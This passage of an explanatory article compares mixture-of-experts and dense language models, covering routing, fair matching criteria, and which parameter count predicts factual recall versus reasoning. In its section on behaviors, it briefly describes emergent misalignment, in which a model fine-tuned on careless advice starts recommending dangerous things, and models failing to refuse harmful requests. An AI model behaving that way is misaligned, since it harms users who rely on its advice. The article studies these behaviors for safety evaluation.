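# Do mixture-of-experts and dense language models differ in safety-relevant behavior at matched capability?

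## What is a mixture-of-experts model, and which behaviors are being compared?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all are transformers, which use a stack of similar layers to turn a list of numbers for each token into a prediction of the next one. A dense model uses all its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, on every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, or sparse model, uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, so it needs less computation than a dense model of the same total size. Most of the leading models with downloadable weights are now MoE models.

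The use of mixture-of-experts models has grown faster than research on their behavior. In *MoE-RBench*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found few evaluations of mixture-of-experts models but many of dense ones. It is therefore uncertain whether the two differ in safety-relevant behavior at matched capability, meaning when they score equally on an agreed set of ability tests.

### From one feed-forward network to many

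The two main parts of a transformer layer are attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. The feed-forward network expands the token's list of *d* numbers to a longer list of *h* numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to *d* numbers. In a dense model, each layer uses the same feed-forward network for every token.

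An MoE layer puts several parallel feed-forward networks, the experts, in place of that single one, and adds a small network called the router. Attention usually stays as it was. Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*, trace the idea to work from 1991 and the modern design to a 2017 paper by Noam Shazeer and colleagues. For a token with the list of numbers *x*, the layer computes

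$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{n} G(x)_i\,E_i(x), \qquad G(x)=\text{top-}k(\text{softmax}(Wx)).$$

The router multiplies *x* by its weight matrix *W*, which gives one score for each of the *n* experts. The softmax function turns those scores into positive weights that add up to one. The top-*k* step keeps the *k* largest weights and sets the rest to zero. Only the experts with nonzero weights run, and the layer multiplies each one's output *E<sub>i</sub>(x)* by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose the router gives expert 3 a weight of 0.40, expert 7 a weight of 0.25 and the other six experts smaller weights. With *k* = 2, the output is 0.40 times the output of expert 3 plus 0.25 times that of expert 7. Some models first rescale the two weights so that they add up to one.

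Multiplying each expert's output by its router weight also makes the router trainable. Ordinary training cannot directly adjust the choice of expert, because that choice is all-or-nothing. But the weight changes smoothly, so training can raise it when the expert helped and lower it when it did not. An expert with a weight of zero does not affect the output for a token and is not updated by training on that token.

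The word "expert" is a little misleading. The model routes each token separately at every layer, so no chemistry expert handles an entire chemistry question, and how much experts specialize at all is an empirical matter. The line between mixture-of-experts and dense models is also not sharp. Sparsity, the share of experts left unused on each token, ranges upward from zero, and Fedus and colleagues point out that a sparse model with a single expert is roughly a dense model.

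### Keeping the experts in use

Without intervention, an expert that happens to do slightly better early in training can get more tokens, improve faster, and so get still more tokens. In the extreme case, called router collapse, a few experts process nearly all the tokens while the rest stay close to untrained. Most developers guard against this with a load-balancing loss, a training penalty that grows when tokens are concentrated on a few experts. Balancing the load also makes better use of hardware, because experts often sit on different chips and an idle expert leaves its chip idle.

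Balance can conflict with specialization. If every small batch of text must be spread evenly over all the experts, some of a batch of pure computer code has to go to experts that would otherwise handle poetry. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a looser version that balances the load over the whole global batch to encourage specialization. For fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues mention a loss that does the opposite of balancing and concentrates the load on a few experts suited to the task.

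Some designs also include shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router's scores and provide a place for processing that all text needs. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two per layer and adds 6 of 64 routed experts, according to *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026), while Qwen3-30B-A3B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B have none. Alibaba's much larger Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B runs one shared expert and 10 of its 512 routed experts, according to *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's sparse Gemma 4 keeps a full dense feed-forward block alongside the routed experts, according to *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers* (2026). Models called "sparse" therefore differ considerably in how much of the network processes every token.

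### Two parameter counts for one model

A dense model has one size, but a sparse model has two: its total parameters, which it must store, and its active parameters, which it uses to process one token. An invented layer illustrates the difference. It has *d* = 1,000, *h* = 4,000, 8 experts and top-2 routing. An expert of the usual current type has three *d* × *h* weight matrices, or 3 × 1,000 × 4,000 = 12 million parameters. The router needs 1,000 weights for each expert. The layer's attention has 4 million parameters, all of which are used for every token.

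| Part of the layer | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Router | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Experts (8 stored, 2 run) | 96,000,000 | 24,000,000 |
| Whole layer | 100,008,000 | 28,008,000 |

A quarter of the experts run, but 28 percent of the parameters are active because attention and the router always run. If the model had 64 experts and still ran two, the total would rise to about 772 million parameters, while the active count would rise only from 28.008 to 28.064 million. Researchers use this in experiments to change the total while keeping the active count nearly fixed. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), a dense model of 81.8 million parameters has a sparse counterpart with the same active count, which runs 4 of its 256 small experts and stores 764.6 million parameters.

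Total and active parameter counts can both be misleading. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) describes a model with 1.01 billion total and 302 million active parameters. By the paper's own formula, about 197 million of the active parameters belong to the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, leaving about 105 million for everything else. The paper also states that active parameters do not translate directly into computation when comparing a dense model with a sparse one.

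Total parameter counts can be just as unclear. The name of Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released in December 2026, indicates 35 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active, and TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) gives the same figures. But Qwen's download page for the model on Hugging Face lists 57 billion. The difference presumably comes from extra lookup tables for short runs of text, which the figure in the name excludes. The total for a related Alibaba model does include such a table, which holds 51 billion parameters according to Constantin (2026), *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*.

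### Which models come in both kinds

The most useful comparisons come from same-family pairs, meaning a dense and an MoE model that one developer released in the same series. Many of these pairs are in Alibaba's Qwen series. heise online's *Qwen3.5 family* covers the Qwen3.5 models. For the next generation, Alibaba Cloud released a dense model and introduced its MoE counterpart in a separate notice. Qwen3.8 also includes both kinds, as 凤凰网's *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026) reports, but its MoE model is about 90 times the size of the dense one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes four dense models and one MoE model.

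| Family | Dense models | MoE models (total / active) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 30B / 3B; 235B / 22B | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| Qwen3.5 | 27B | 35B / 3B; 122B / 10B; 397B / 17B | heise online |
| Qwen3.6 | 27B | 35B / 3B | Alibaba Cloud |
| Qwen3.8 | 27B | 2.4T / 95B | 凤凰网 |
| Gemma 4 | 2.3B, 4.5B, 12B, 31B | 26B / 3.8B | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |

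B stands for billion and T for trillion. The two smallest Gemma models store 5 and 8 billion parameters, including their lookup tables. The OLMo and LFM2 families also have both mixture-of-experts and dense models.

Closed models mostly cannot be compared this way because their developers generally do not publish either parameter count. For example, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* includes a ranking based on human votes up to June 2026. It lists the architecture and size of all 13 open entries, 11 of them sparse, but has only dashes for the top-ranked model, Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.

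### The behaviors

Calibration is how closely the confidence a model gives matches how often it is right. If a model gives 80 percent confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together and reads "95 percent sure" will probably not check further. If such answers are right only 70 percent of the time, the overstated confidence causes harm. The same risk arises when an automated system uses a model's confidence to decide whether a person should review its work. A common measure, the expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups.

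Self-knowledge is a model's ability to tell which questions it can answer and to decline the others. Asked for the opening hours of a village library, a model with good self-knowledge says it doesn't know them. A model without it may invent a plausible timetable, and may invent a legal precedent or a dosage just as fluently. Training choices affect this ability. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* states that adding examples of hedging and refusal improved factual accuracy scores without lowering other scores. A difference in self-knowledge between two developers' models may therefore be due entirely to training, even if only one of them is a mixture-of-experts model.

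Consistency means giving the same answer or decision when the wording or the serving conditions change but the question does not. For example, a tenant who asks in formal English whether a landlord can keep a deposit should get the same advice if they ask again in slang, or resend the identical message when the server is processing many requests together. Safety testing depends on consistency because a test covers only a tiny sample of phrasings and conditions, and a model that refuses a dangerous request during testing may accept it in use.

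Refusal of harmful requests is the most familiar of the five behaviors. A model should decline to help someone break into a neighbor's email but still help a person who has lost the password to their own account. Failing to refuse is more dangerous in a more capable model, because it gives more useful help to someone who means harm.

The last behavior is resistance to becoming misaligned after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on old support chats in which staff gave customers careless advice, and find that the model also starts recommending dangerous things in conversations about health or money. Researchers call this spread from narrow bad examples to broad misbehavior emergent misalignment. They usually track it with a misalignment rate, the share of responses that a judge scores as harmful or misaligned,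 though each study sets its own threshold. Milder damage is easier to cause. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a handful of examples was enough to make a well-aligned model produce harmful content. Anyone can fine-tune a model with open weights, so the developer may have safety-tested a version that few people end up using.

### Two opposed expectations

One argument for sparse models is that they store far more than dense models that use the same compute, and the extra capacity might help them represent more fully what is true, what is dangerous and what a user is really asking. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) offers some evidence of this capacity. It tests probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, here to separate true statements from false ones. The probe's error was 0.044 on the sparse Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The trend for dense Qwen3.5 models gives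 0.089 at 3 billion parameters, the sparse model's active size, and 0.028 at 34.7 billion, its total size. A straight line between those two points on logarithmic axes would put the sparse model level with a dense one of roughly 13 billion parameters, well above its active size. But a probe measures what researchers can read out of a model, and a model can still produce a falsehood when its internal activity distinguishes true from false. Extra capacity can also store more mistakes, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it may strengthen false beliefs picked up in training.

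The reason for the opposite expectation is that each token passes through only some of the experts. If a model runs 8 of the 128 experts in a layer for each token, each expert processes an average of one token in sixteen, or about 62,500 tokens from a safety training set of a million. An expert that mostly handles a rare language might process almost none. Harmful requests routed to such experts could then be handled by parts of the network that safety training barely changed.

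Older fine-tuning results give this worry some support. Fedus and colleagues review several papers in which sparse models did worse than dense ones when fine-tuned on new tasks. They also report that the best fine-tuning settings differ sharply between the two kinds, so part of the gap may arise because researchers tuned sparse models with settings suited to dense ones. The newer *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* finds that sparse models overfit more to repeated data. Safety examples are scarce compared with ordinary text, and repeating them many times may make a sparse model overfit to them.

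The gaps could easily be smaller than this suggests. Attention, the router and any shared experts learn from every token of the safety data. A single example also reaches many experts. If routing were random, a 100-token example would miss a given expert in a given layer less than 0.2 percent of the time. Routing is not random, though, and the more experts specialize, the more this figure may understate how often an example misses one.

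Both expectations can be true at once. A sparse model might behave more safely than a dense model of its active size but less safely than one of its total size. The conclusion would then depend on which dense model counts as a fair match.

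## What counts as a fair match between a sparse and a dense model?

The right dense match for a sparse model depends on the purpose of the comparison. Researchers match the two by active parameters, total parameters, training compute or measured capability. For Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion total parameters, 3 billion active), these four criteria lead to three different dense models from the same family.

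| Match on | Question | Left uncontrolled | Closest dense Qwen3 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Do extra stored experts help at a similar cost per token? | Memory, ability | 4B |
| Total parameters | Which kind is better for a given amount of memory? | Computation per token, ability | 32B |
| Training compute | Which kind is better for a given training budget? | Size, amount of text read, ability | 4B |
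| Measured capability | Do equally able models still behave differently? | Size, cost, abilities outside the tests | 14B |

The last row is based on the 15 benchmarks that the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives for the models before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The sparse model averages 69.5 on them, while the dense models average 60.7 (4B), 68.7 (14B) and 72.6 (32B). A researcher could therefore accurately report that the sparse model is far more capable than its dense match, about as capable, or less capable, depending on which dense model they chose as the match.

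### What each criterion holds fixed

Matching on active parameters keeps the computation per token roughly equal, which suits a company that pays for computation. But the sparse model still has far more total parameters, about ten times as many in the Qwen3 case, so a difference in behavior could come from either the routing or the extra parameters. The outcome also depends on how much text the models are trained on. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2,000 training runs matched this way. From 50 million active parameters upward, even badly configured sparse models often beat dense ones. At 10 and 20 million, they consistently failed to, and the results resembled those of the larger models only with 20 and 5 times as much training data, respectively.

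Matching on total parameters suits someone whose graphics card holds only so much. There is also a theoretical reason to care about the total. Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026), in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, studied a simplified setting in which *K* experts with *d<sub>e</sub>* parameters each, and a router with *d<sub>g</sub>*, learn from *n* examples. Their bound on the estimation error is, up to logarithmic factors and a cost for routing, of the order

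$$\frac{K d_e + d_g}{n}.$$

In the worst case, a sparse model needs as much data as its total size suggests, even if only two of its *K* experts run on any one input, because different inputs use different experts. The weakness of matching by total size is that the dense model does much more computation per token. In an extreme case from *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a dense model with the same 84.7 million parameters as a sparse one did about 93 times as much computation in its feed-forward layers. It performed much better than the sparse model, while a dense model with equal computation performed slightly worse.

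Training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. A sparse model with a fifth of the active parameters can therefore train on about five times as many tokens with the same compute. Matching models on training compute makes sense for a developer deciding what to build, but it complicates a safety comparison because the sparse model may also have trained on more text about poisons or software exploits.

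Some researchers look for a single effective size between the active and total parameter counts. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) multiplies the expert parameters by the square root of the share of experts that run. This rule is based more on intuition than on a fit to data. In the invented layer from the previous section, 2 of 8 experts run, so the multiplier is one half. The 96 million expert parameters count as 48 million and the whole layer as about 52 million, compared with 28 million active and 100 million stored.

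*The qs Inequality* (2026) instead works backward from results. It starts from a sparse model with 1.3 billion active parameters that reached a loss (prediction error) of 2.12, where a dense model of the same active size reached 2.34. Under a standard scaling law, a dense model's loss falls in proportion to its size raised to the power 0.076. The dense model that would equal the sparse one is then larger by a factor of

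$$\left(\frac{2.34}{2.12}\right)^{1/0.076}\approx 3.7,$$

which makes it about 4.8 billion parameters. For a sparse model with 350 million active parameters the factor is 5.3. A fixed conversion rate from sparse to dense size therefore seems unlikely.

### The TinyStories experiment

The clearest evidence that the choice of match can determine which model does better comes from very small models. Wael (2026), in *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, trained one sparse and two dense models on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. All three had four layers and shared the same data, tokenizer, optimizer, learning-rate schedule, context length and evaluation. The sparse model had four experts per layer and used two of them for each token. Wael set the widths of the dense models so that one matched the sparse model's active parameter count and the other matched its total parameter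 count. Wael trained each model three times on 426.3 million tokens, using a different random seed each time for the starting weights and the order of the data.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Validation loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, active match | 14.89M | 14.89M | 1.6545 | 5.231 |
| Sparse | 21.06M | 14.77M | 1.5788 | 4.849 |
| Dense, total match | 21.06M | 21.06M | 1.5608 | 4.763 |

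Validation loss is the prediction error on text held out from training, and perplexity is the same quantity on another scale; lower is better for both. For every seed, the sparse model had a lower loss than the smaller dense model, by 0.0740 to 0.0780, and a higher loss than the larger one, by 0.0159 to 0.0199. The first gap grew during training, and the second shrank but never closed. Linear interpolation between the two dense models matches the sparse model's loss to that of a dense model with just under 20 million parameters. The square-root rule gives about 17.4 million.

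Even this careful match is imperfect. In all three models, more than half of the active parameters are in the table that converts tokens to numbers. Without that table, the sparse model has about 7.1 million active parameters, while the model it is matched with has about 5.3 million. This difference may explain part of the sparse model's lead.

The models that people use are also more than a thousand times larger than those in the experiment and are trained on far more varied text. Wael measured only loss, and a model that can do little more than continue a children's story can't be used to test whether it refuses dangerous requests. The result is a warning about method and doesn't show which architecture is safer.

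### Can a sparse model win at equal total size?

In Wael's experiment, the dense model of equal total size also used more training compute, because it used more parameters on each of the same tokens. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage by comparing models with the same total parameters and training compute, and in the strictest version the same text. The study covered nearly 200 models of about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 of about 7 billion.

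The outcome depended on the activation rate, the share of its parameters that a model uses on each token. With compute fixed, a lower rate allows more training tokens but less computation on each. The best rate was about 20 percent at both sizes. Among the 2-billion-parameter models, sparse ones beat the dense baseline at rates between roughly 15 and 48 percent. The best sparse model reached an error of 0.4857 bits per character, against 0.4921 for the dense model. A dense model with nearly twice the compute did better than both, at 0.4808.

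Many current sparse models use a smaller share of their parameters per token than that. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 10 percent, and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B uses about 4 percent. The study is therefore weak evidence that either would beat a dense model with the same total size and training budget.

The claim also depends on a well-tuned sparse design, which Li and colleagues searched for first, and on a lot of training text. At the best rate, a sparse model does about 1/4.6 of the dense model's computation per token, so it must train on 4.6 times as many tokens to use the same compute budget (299 billion instead of 65 billion). *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from over 280 training runs. Its rule of thumb is that a sparse model with *n* experts, up to eight, beats a dense model of the same total size if it trains on *n* times as many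 tokens. The rule assumes that the dense model is the best size for its compute budget. If that dense model has 1.1 billion parameters and trains on 8 billion tokens, a four-expert model of the same total size would need 32 billion tokens.

To match the training data as well, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter sparse model on the dense model's 68 billion tokens for about 4.65 passes. Its error was 0.4590, compared with 0.4543 for a sparse model trained only on fresh text and 0.4736 for the dense baseline. But the dense baseline was a weak comparison because it was trained on only 10.5 tokens per parameter, about half the usual guideline of 20. A second dense model, trained with nearly twice the compute and 20 tokens per parameter, had an error of 0.4594, almost the same as the sparse model trained on repeated data.

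The models tied in prediction error but showed large differences in ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the sparse model trained on repeated data scored 24.57, about what random guessing would give, and the dense model scored 31.26. On MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, the sparse model scored higher, at 48.94 to the dense model's 35.98.

### Why capability is the right standard, and why it is hard to meet

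Matching sparse and dense models on ability rather than size helps show whether architecture changes safety-relevant behavior apart from its effect on ability. Ability affects most of these behaviors. A model that knows more has fewer wrong answers to be overconfident about, and a model that follows instructions better may follow both its safety rules and cleverly worded harmful requests more closely. A comparison by size mixes these effects with any effect of routing. Evaluators already measure ability, so they mainly need to know whether architecture adds information about risk.

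A reasonable objection to matching on capability is that sparse designs may matter for safety precisely because they deliver more capability for the same money, and this kind of match removes that effect. A company with a fixed budget must choose between a more capable sparse model and a less capable dense one. Matching on compute or memory is better for that decision, but it does not show whether a difference in behavior comes from sparsity or from capability.

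To see how much this can matter, suppose a developer gives four models the same safety training and sends each the same thousand harmful requests.

| Invented model | Ability score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 4B | 50 | 14% |
| Dense, 14B | 65 | 11% |
| Dense, 32B | 75 | 9% |
| Sparse, 30B total, 3B active | 65 | 11% |

The sparse model gives harmful answers 11 percent of the time. It looks less safe than the dense model with the same total parameters (9 percent), safer than the one with the same active parameters (14 percent), and as safe as the one with the same ability (11 percent). In this example, harmful answers fall steadily as ability rises, and sparsity has no separate effect. Matching on ability can also uncover a gap. If the sparse model had given harmful answers 14 percent of the time, it would have looked as safe as the 4B model but less safe than the 14B model,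 which matches its ability.

The example gives each model a single ability score, but real models have many abilities that do not rise together. Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues observed this in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021). They trained dense models of up to 13 billion parameters and sparse ones of up to 1.1 trillion, all on 300 billion tokens, and estimated how much more compute a dense model would need to equal a sparse one. It needed 8 to 16 times as much on text like the training data, but only 2 to 4 times as much on less familiar text, where the factor shrank as the models grew. On a set of mathematics problems, the largest sparse model barely beat a dense model that used similar compute, with a perplexity of 7.63 against 7.66. They concluded that the two kinds of model generalize differently, but could not identify what made a task favorable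 to sparse models.

Their results also show that models matched on average score can still differ on individual tasks. The 1.1-trillion-parameter sparse model averaged 75.0 on six tasks, and the 13-billion-parameter dense model averaged 74.2. The sparse model led by 4.9 points on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and trailed by 1.2 on WinoGrande, where it works out what a pronoun refers to.

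Two models that match before fine-tuning may not match afterward. Artetxe and colleagues tested a sparse model with 207 billion parameters and a dense one with 2.7 billion. Before fine-tuning, the sparse model scored 70.5 on HellaSwag and the dense model scored 65.9. After fine-tuning on the task, the dense model rose to 90.0 and the sparse model fell to 42.2. They used the same fine-tuning settings for both, which may have been poor for the sparse model. Still, anyone who fine-tunes a matched pair to see which becomes misaligned should measure ability again afterward.

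In an early comparison from the same study, Artetxe and colleagues gave dense and sparse models two tests of social stereotypes. The two kinds scored comparably, especially at larger sizes, and larger models of both kinds generally showed more stereotyping. The study matched models by compute rather than ability.

Newer models can also score alike on one benchmark and differ on others. Before post-training, the dense Qwen3-14B scores 81.1 on MMLU and the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 81.4. The dense model leads by 3.0 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. The sparse model leads by 4.0 on GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and by 4.8 on MultiPL-E, which tests programming in several languages.

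In controlled training experiments, *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) found that adding experts at a fixed active size keeps improving memorization while reasoning levels off. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) found that models with equal training loss can differ in reasoning. Two models that are equal at mathematics may therefore differ in how many facts they recall. That difference would make a comparison of how often they invent facts unfair, though it might matter little when comparing how they respond to insults. Researchers should match models on the abilities most likely to affect the behavior under study.

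### What else differs within a same-family pair

Comparing models from the same family avoids many differences between developers, but such models rarely differ only in architecture. They may also differ in distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one's output. Alibaba put its flagship Qwen3 models through four stages of post-training and distilled the smaller ones, which took about a tenth of the computing time. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), which describes a later model trained with the same distillation method, names the dense Qwen3-32B and the sparse Qwen3-235B-A22B as teachers. A comparison of Qwen3-32B with the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B therefore probably compares a model that went through all four stages with a distilled one. If the sparse model refuses fewer harmful requests, the cause may be imperfect imitation of its teacher's refusals rather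 than its architecture.

A sparse and a dense model trained on the same number of tokens use different amounts of training compute unless they also have the same number of active parameters. All the Qwen3 models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, but the 14B dense model took more than four times as much compute to train as the 30B sparse one. The dense model was also trained on about 2,600 tokens per stored parameter, compared with about 1,200 for the sparse one.

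Post-training may have to differ because a method that works on one kind of model can fail on the other. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports this for GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and reinforces the better ones. The standard version works on a 14B dense model but breaks on a 30B-A3B sparse one. A developer who changes the method for the sparse model may also change how it refuses or expresses doubt. Such effects can be large. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates models' sizes from the facts they recall, concludes that differences from post-training, distillation and refusal habits "dwarf the architecture gap". Sparse models from the GLM series recalled as much as expected of models about three times their size, while one DeepSeek variant recalled only as much as expected of a model about a tenth of its size.

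Release dates matter when the closest available match comes from an older generation. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* rates Qwen3-14B as comparable to the earlier Qwen2.5-32B, and Qwen3-32B to Qwen2.5-72B. One generation of better data and training improved performance about as much as doubling the model's size. A new sparse model could easily beat an old dense one because of these improvements alone. Later models may also have had newer safety training.

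Researchers can introduce a confound themselves by quantizing a model, which means storing its parameters at lower precision to save memory. Sparse models are more likely to be quantized because their total size is large. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compares the internal activity of several dense and sparse models, all at 16-bit precision except the sparse Mixtral-8x7B, which runs at 8 bits. Any oddity in Mixtral's results could come from quantization.

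Even a large difference within a pair can be hard to interpret. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) compares the largest values that appear inside models as they process text. The peak in the dense Qwen3-32B was 35,328, more than 23 times the peak of 1,512 in the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paper treats the contrast as observational because it has only two such pairs and the developers may have trained the members of each differently.

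## Which parameter count predicts what a sparse model knows and can work out?

A sparse model's total parameter count better predicts how many facts it can recall, but its active parameter count is often the better predictor of how well it reasons, so neither count alone is enough to predict its capability. The evidence on recall is stronger because it comes from both released models and controlled training experiments, while the evidence on reasoning comes mostly from small research models.

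### Measuring what a model remembers

The largest comparison of recall is *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI. It starts from the idea that a model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but can only recall the year a small town was founded if it has stored that fact, which takes up parameters. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) estimated from controlled datasets that a model can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 30 billion parameters can store 60 billion bits, or 7.5 gigabytes.

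The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, from the capital of Norway to the country where a mountain called Tadekho Hill is located (Canada). A question's tier depends on which of six models of increasing size answer it correctly. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answers it correctly but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model does not. About a quarter of the questions ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person. A correct guess at the field alone earns half credit.

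A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers. A wrong answer and an "I don't know" both count as zero, so a model that often declines to answer can score lower than its knowledge warrants. Reasoning before answering usually makes little difference, as one would expect on a test of stored facts. Across 30 pairs of the same model with and without written reasoning, the average gain was 2.3 points, and it disappeared on the most obscure questions.

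### Recall follows total parameters

Bojie Li fitted straight lines to the scores of open models with known sizes:

$$\text{score}=a+b\,\log_{10}N.$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters in billions, and the slope *b* is the gain in score from having ten times as many. R-squared is the share of the variation in scores that size accounts for.

| Models | Size used | *a* | *b* | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
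| 52 dense | All parameters | 0.245 | 0.151 | 0.88 |
| 41 MoE | Total parameters | 0.282 | 0.145 | 0.67 |
| 41 MoE | Active parameters | 0.453 | 0.144 | 0.41 |

Ten times as many total parameters add about 15 points to recall scores in dense models and 14.5 in MoE models. The MoE slope by active parameters is nearly the same, so the slopes do little to show which count better predicts recall. The heights of the lines are more informative. For a sparse model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, the MoE lines predict a score of about 50 percent from total size and 52 percent from active size. A typical dense model scores 47 percent at 30 billion parameters but only 32 percent at 3 billion. The sparse model's recall is therefore close to that of a dense model of about its total size, or a slightly larger one.

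The same pattern holds among Google's Gemma models. The sparse Gemma 4 model, with 26 billion total and 3.8 billion active parameters, scored 45.2 percent, close to the 47.0 percent of the dense 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The older dense Gemma 3 models scored 46.5 percent at 27 billion parameters, 40.0 percent at 12 billion and 33.0 percent at 4 billion. Comparing generations is less of a problem for recall than for other abilities, because Bojie Li found no detectable improvement in recall over time among models of a given size.

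### Could the sample explain the result?

Most of the MoE models in the sample are large, and most of the dense ones are small. Fitting one line to all of them gives a slope of 0.159, which is steeper than the slope for either group alone, so the combined line partly reflects the difference between the groups. Its high R-squared of 0.91 is therefore not good evidence that MoE and dense models store facts equally well. Comparing total with active parameters avoids this problem because both fits use the same 41 MoE models.

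The 41 models are not independent observations, however, because several come from the same developers and some are later versions of the same model. At least four of the DeepSeek models tested each have 671 billion total parameters, and they scored between 65.9 and 70.3 percent. If DeepSeek's training data were unusually rich in facts, that would affect the fit several times over. Models with more total parameters also tend to have more active ones, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the two counts.

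Individual models can also be far from the line. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion total and 17 billion active parameters, and it recalled about as much as expected of an 18-billion-parameter model. That result alone would suggest that active parameters determine recall, but Bojie Li suspects that the model declines to answer many questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 77.3 percent with written reasoning and 60.1 percent without it. By the MoE slope, that gap equals a fifteenfold difference in size.

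The dataset also mislabels OpenAI's two sparse GPT-OSS models as dense. This probably matters little, because the dense slope is still 0.150 when the fit leaves out all models that reason before answering, including these two.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found more serious problems in an earlier version of the paper. That version subtracted points for wrong answers, but its code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or incorrect. Correcting both problems reduced the estimated size of the top closed models from about 10 trillion to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Bojie Li replied that AI agents had helped produce the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

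The revised version removes the penalty for wrong answers and drops 89 flawed questions. The estimates for closed models remain very uncertain, but total parameters still predict recall better than active ones, by a similar margin. The R-squared is 0.67 for total parameters and 0.41 for active ones, compared with 0.79 and 0.51 in the earlier version.

### Phone books and shortest paths

Controlled training removes most of these doubts. In one experiment, Jelassi and colleagues trained small dense and sparse models to memorize invented phone books of five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. They then found the largest phone book for which each model could recall more than 90 percent of the numbers. Sparse models matched dense ones with the same total parameters, even when only 2 of 64 experts ran on each token. All the models had 12 layers, and none had safety training that might lead it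 to withhold an answer.

A second experiment tested reasoning. The models trained on a million networks of connected points, learning to give the shortest path between two points. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 new networks. Adding experts helped only a little, and active parameters predicted accuracy better than total parameters did.

The same study offers a mathematical explanation, based on a simplified transformer that has one layer and runs one expert per token. For memory, suppose the model must learn an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each of *n* random inputs. A dense model needs about *n* parameters, because *n* arbitrary labels contain *n* bits of information and each parameter holds only a few. A sparse model can divide the inputs among *K* experts, so that each remembers about *n*/*K* of them. If *m* is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents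 each token, the number of active parameters is roughly

$$\frac{n}{K}+Km,$$

where the second term is the cost of the router. For a million inputs, a width of 100 and 100 experts, this comes to about 20,000 active parameters, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The total is still about a million, as in the dense model.

The reasoning task was to decide whether a network of points contains a two-step path between two given points. The model has to compare the points connected to the start with those connected to the end. Attention must first compress this information into a list of numbers whose length equals the model's width. If the list is too short, some of the information is lost before any expert runs, and adding experts can't recover it. The width needed grows almost in proportion to the number of points in the network.

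A dense model can use all its parameters for width, but a sparse one has to divide them among its experts. With the same total, a sparse model with *K* experts is narrower by a factor of √*K*, so one with 64 experts is only an eighth as wide. The proof shows how experts can add memory without adding reasoning, but it covers a single layer, and real models have dozens of layers in which to make such a comparison. It also does not address whether width limits large models.

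### From puzzles to ordinary text

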